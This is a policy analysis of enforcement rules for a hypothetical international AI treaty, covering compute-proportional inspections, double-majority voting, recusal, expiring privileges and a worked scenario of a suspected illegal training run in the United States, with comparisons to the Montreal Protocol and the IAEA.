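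Some power to waive penalties should remain. An emergency may justify an exception, and officials with no lawful way to make one may deny the facts instead. But each waiver should expire quickly, come with published reasons, and be available to any country in the same position. If waivers lasted 30 days, a great power that wanted to shield an ally throughout a 100-day training run would have to defend its decision four times.

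## Rules and institutions that could make AI enforcement more even-handed

A waiver that expires after 30 days limits favouritism at the end of a case, but favouritism can also arise earlier, when officials choose which sites to visit or governments decide which rules apply to whom. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has remedies for several of these problems, although it never had to stop a great power from building something it thought vital to its security.

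### Inspections in proportion to computing power

One way to make inspections more even-handed is to base the number of visits on how much there is to inspect. Suppose a treaty has 50 members and pays for 100 inspections a year. One member holds 60% of the world's AI computing power, another 25% and a third 15%, while the other 47 have almost none. Under a proportional rule, the three would receive 60, 25 and 15 inspections. Equal shares would give every member two, so inspectors would make 94 of their 100 visits to countries with almost nothing to inspect. If the computing power were spread over 500 equal-sized data centres, the proportional rule would give each a 20% chance of a visit each year. With equal shares, the leader's 300 data centres would each have a chance below 1%.

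Actual computing power is even more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. If inspections were allocated in proportion to these shares, the United States would receive 72 of every 100, China about 10 and all other countries about 18. Allocating them by number of data centres would instead give Germany more inspections than China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts 5,427 data centres in the United States, and La Nación's *Estos son los países que más albergan centros de datos* gives the index's figures for Germany (529), Britain (523) and China (449).

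China's share of the world's AI computing power is hard to estimate because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (the unit converts different AI chips into Nvidia H100s). Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which implies roughly 1.3 million from other sources. Given Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million, China's share could be between 9% and 17%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million, including chips that Chinese users rent abroad, but gives that figure as accurate only to within a factor of ten.

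If the treaty relied on what governments declared, a state that hid chips would receive fewer inspections. The inspectorate should therefore reserve some visits for undeclared sites and specific suspicions. It would also need to recalculate the shares at least once a year, since world capacity has been growing 3.3-fold annually. It should publish its visits by owner as well as by country, because five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Otherwise, inspectors could fill Malaysia's quota at Malaysian-owned data centres and never enter an American-owned one nearby.

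Under existing treaties, inspection limits can rise more slowly than the amount of material or number of sites to be inspected. Under the standard IAEA safeguards agreement, the maximum inspection effort at a plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% generally rises with the square root of the amount of material, so four times the material allows twice the effort. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits inspections of plants that make less dangerous chemicals to three a year plus 5% of a country's declared sites, with a maximum of 20. This allows five inspections a year in a country with 40 such sites, or one for every eight sites, but only 20 in a country with 1,000, or one for every 50.

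American negotiators would probably want a similar limit, because strict proportion would mean seven inspections in the United States for each one in China. Allocating inspections by the square root of each country's total would reduce that ratio to less than three, but each American chip would then be less likely to be checked than a Chinese one. The best reason for Washington to accept strict proportion is that the same formula would get inspectors into China's largest data centres.

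### Majorities of both groups

If each state had one vote, countries without frontier AI developers could easily outvote those that have them, but if votes were proportional to computing power, the United States would have a majority by itself.

The Montreal Protocol originally combined the two. Two-thirds of the members voting had to agree to change the limits on a chemical, and they had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption. A 1990 amendment, published by UNEP (the UN Environment Programme), replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of the developing countries voting and of the other members voting. Under an AI version of the original consumption test, nothing could pass without the United States, and China would have no comparable protection.

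The protocol's Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries pay for the switch to safer chemicals, uses the same double majority. Under UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee*, each group chooses seven of the committee's 14 members, and the chair alternates between the groups every year. The committee first tries to reach consensus. If it fails and all 14 members vote, a decision needs ten votes, including at least four from each group. Any four developing countries or any four donors can therefore block a decision.

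The fund's committee mostly decides how to spend money, which is easier than deciding whether to punish a member. In an AI treaty, the result would also depend on who belonged to the leading group. If it contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have the veto it has in MIRI's draft. If it contained seven states, the United States would need three others to block a decision. A numerical test for membership, such as having 1% of the world's computing power, would make it harder to pack the group with friendly states. A great power might accept double majorities because smaller states could not outvote the leaders as a group, though in a larger group it would lose the power to block decisions alone.

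### Later duties for developing countries

The Montreal Protocol deals with unequal starting points by giving some countries more time to reach similar limits. UNEP's *Article 5* allowed developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person to delay their first cuts for ten years. Developing countries also have until 2030 to end nearly all use of HCFCs, a family of refrigerants and solvents, ten years longer than richer countries had.

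The protocol also protects developing countries when richer members fail to deliver the money or technology they promised. A developing country can give notice that it cannot comply for this reason, and nobody can then start non-compliance proceedings against it until the members have met to consider the problem. The NPT gives non-nuclear-weapon states no similar protection when the nuclear powers fail to disarm.

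China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until its members agreed on the fund in 1990, then joined within two years. Every UN member now belongs. The richer countries had good reason to compromise, because growing production in China and India could have cancelled out their own cuts.

Delaying compliance would be riskier for AI than for refrigerants. A small country's refrigerants add only a little to the damage, but a single training run could be dangerous wherever it happened. Extra time therefore suits duties such as registering chips and setting up audits. It could also let latecomers train models equivalent to those that others already keep, such as DeepSeek-R1, without letting them exceed the limit on the most dangerous runs.

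### Reserved seats and recusal

The IAEA's Board of Governors gives technologically advanced countries a privileged position without letting any of them decide alone. As Wasil and colleagues describe, 13 of its 35 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. The IAEA's full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms, keeping a balance between regions. In June 2025, 19 members voted to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Russia and China could not block the finding by voting against it. But the board can only refer a violator to the Security Council, where both countries have vetoes.

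An AI treaty could reserve seats for the countries with the most computing power. This would guarantee the United States and China a voice in every decision, which they might value more than the chance to win a seat by election. But unless another rule prevented it, they would also vote in cases against themselves.

The Montreal Protocol restricts the role of interested states in its Implementation Committee, whose ten elected members consider possible violations. Under UNEP's *Annex IV*, both the accuser and the accused can take part in the discussion but not in drafting or adopting the recommendations. If an AI agreement had the same rule and China accused an American company, neither government could help draft or adopt the recommendations, which could make the rule easier for Washington to accept.

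The committee only makes recommendations, and the recusal rule does not cover the later decision by all the members. An AI treaty should extend the rule to the final vote and make the exclusion automatic. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes, but the permanent members have mostly ignored this requirement. Recusal also leaves allies free to vote. The treaty could at least bar two accused states from voting in each other's cases, which France and Germany did over their deficits.

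### Opening cases and explaining why they end

Governments are often reluctant to accuse one another, as the lack of challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention shows. Under the Montreal Protocol, the secretariat can raise a possible violation itself, so no government has to make the accusation. The secretariat can choose whether to ask the government concerned for an explanation, but it has much less discretion after that. If the government does not reply within three months, or the matter remains unresolved, the secretariat must normally report it to the members and inform the protocol's implementation committee.

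Letting an independent secretariat refer cases addresses selective enforcement at the accusation stage. This could appeal to a great power because a rival could not control which cases went forward, and the great power's allies would not have to choose between accusing it and staying silent. However, an AI secretariat would need deadlines of days to act before a training run finished.

Decisions to drop a case need similar scrutiny. Under the Montreal Protocol, anyone can ask for the committee's report, with confidential information removed, and UNEP publishes a list of recommendations. In 2025, for example, the committee explained that Armenia had not supplied enough information to justify changing the baseline for its cuts. Explaining why a small state's request was refused is less sensitive, though, than explaining why a powerful state was left alone.

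The International Criminal Court has had to give reasons for not pursuing cases. When its prosecutor closed her inquiry into British soldiers in Iraq, she published a report of more than 180 pages. A state that refers a situation can also ask the judges to review a decision not to investigate. Comoros did so after the prosecutor declined in 2014 to investigate an Israeli raid on a flotilla bound for Gaza. The judges asked her to reconsider, and she declined again.

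Other states can quote published reasons in their own cases, though those reasons don't force an enforcer to act. A great power might accept publication because a detailed explanation would help it if it were falsely accused.

### Privileges that expire unless members renew them

If a great power will join only in return for a privilege, the treaty can limit this inequality in the rules by making the privilege temporary. Under the Montreal Protocol, for example, members can allow continued use of a banned chemical for purposes they agree are critical. The United States repeatedly requested such exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide. The amount members permitted fell from about 9,500 tonnes for 2005 to less than 300 for 2016, and then the United States stopped asking. The need to reapply was only part of the reason, because farmers had also found substitutes by then.

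An AI treaty could let leading states keep certain closed models or military data centres for two years at a time. Under the Multilateral Fund's voting rule, four developing countries could then block the renewal of this privilege. If the privilege instead continued until members revoked it, four leading states could block its revocation.

A great power could accept an expiring privilege because it would have the benefit while trust was lowest. The rule would at least require it to ask the other members for renewal, but it could threaten to leave each time and they might give in, so the privilege might never end.

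### A suspected training run in the United States

Suppose an AI treaty has adopted all these rules and limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP. Its board has 13 seats for leading states and 22 elected seats, and decides by the Multilateral Fund's double majority. An American company has registered a site with 2,000 advanced chips and says it only runs existing models for customers there. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the site could reach the training limit in about 14.5 days. Under the Montreal Protocol's three-month deadline for answering, the company could perform about six times the permitted computation before it had to respond.

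The hypothetical treaty therefore uses a much faster timetable:

| Day | What happens | How the United States could obstruct it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The secretariat receives an alert and opens a case | Question the source |
| 1–3 | The company explains its use of the chips | Withhold records as trade secrets |
| 4–6 | Inspectors visit the site | Refuse entry on security grounds |
| 7–9 | Independent experts estimate the size of the run | Dispute the estimate |
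| 10–11 | The board votes on whether the run is illegal | Persuade allies to vote against |
| 12 | The board orders the company to stop | Let the company continue |

The alert could come from a mismatch between several records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a register of chips, identity checks on computing customers and reviews of data-centre logs. In this case the register shows 2,000 chips, but the customer records account for only 200, and electricity use is high day and night. This justifies asking questions but does not prove a violation, because the company might be running a large internal project that the treaty allows.

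Inspectors use one of their reserve visits. The hosts may cover screens and equipment, but must let the inspectors count the chips and compare log samples with the company's explanation. If the government refuses, the secretariat publishes the refusal and the board orders a temporary pause, so the government cannot end the case just by invoking secrecy. If the visit supports the company's explanation, the secretariat closes the case and publishes its reasons.

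In this example, the experts conclude that the company has begun an illegal run. The United States is recused, so it can speak but not vote. China can vote because it did not bring the case, although Washington would surely complain that its main rival was helping to judge it. With 34 members voting, a finding needs at least 23 votes, including seven of the 12 remaining leading states and 12 of the 22 elected ones. If six leading states were American allies and voted against, the finding would fail even with 28 votes in favour, so the United States could still influence the result despite its recusal.

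Suppose the allies instead support the finding and the board orders the company to stop, but the American government tells the company to continue. Better design can't solve this problem. Rules can determine who investigates and who judges, but no other state can force the United States to obey. A ban on new chips would not stop a run on chips already installed, and an attack on the data centre could start a war between nuclear powers.

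### Pressure after a refusal

Publicity would still give American legislators, courts, employees and investors an official finding that did not come from a rival government. It would probably achieve most if the administration was divided or the company had misled it. If the president had secretly approved the run because he thought it vital, publicity might achieve very little. It could also persuade China that the limit had collapsed. The board could reduce that danger by publishing recent inspection results from other leading states at the same time, if those states were still complying.

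If the United States trained a forbidden model, reciprocity would let other members withdraw something of similar value. China could suspend American inspectors' access to its sites, but then both countries would know less, as happened under New START. China could also start a forbidden training run of its own, which would punish the United States by adding to the danger the treaty was meant to prevent. Closing markets to the illegal model would be safer. A few small countries could not do much damage this way, but the European Union, India and Japan together might make the American run less profitable.

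Taking away privileges requires the least force. The United States could lose its reserved seat and its access to other countries' inspection reports, and its permission for closed military sites could lapse at the next renewal. Russia lost its seat on the governing council of the chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, when it stood for re-election in 2023 and other members voted for different candidates. But Russia remained in the organisation, and the United States later accused it of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from a new AI model would probably accept the embarrassment of losing a seat.

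The same finding against a Malaysian company could bring much harsher penalties, because other countries would have less reason to fear retaliation. Members could promise not to punish a weaker state more severely than they had punished a leading one for a similar training run. That would make penalties more equal, but only by making them lighter for weaker states, and a government that believed these runs could cause a catastrophe would have good reason to refuse.
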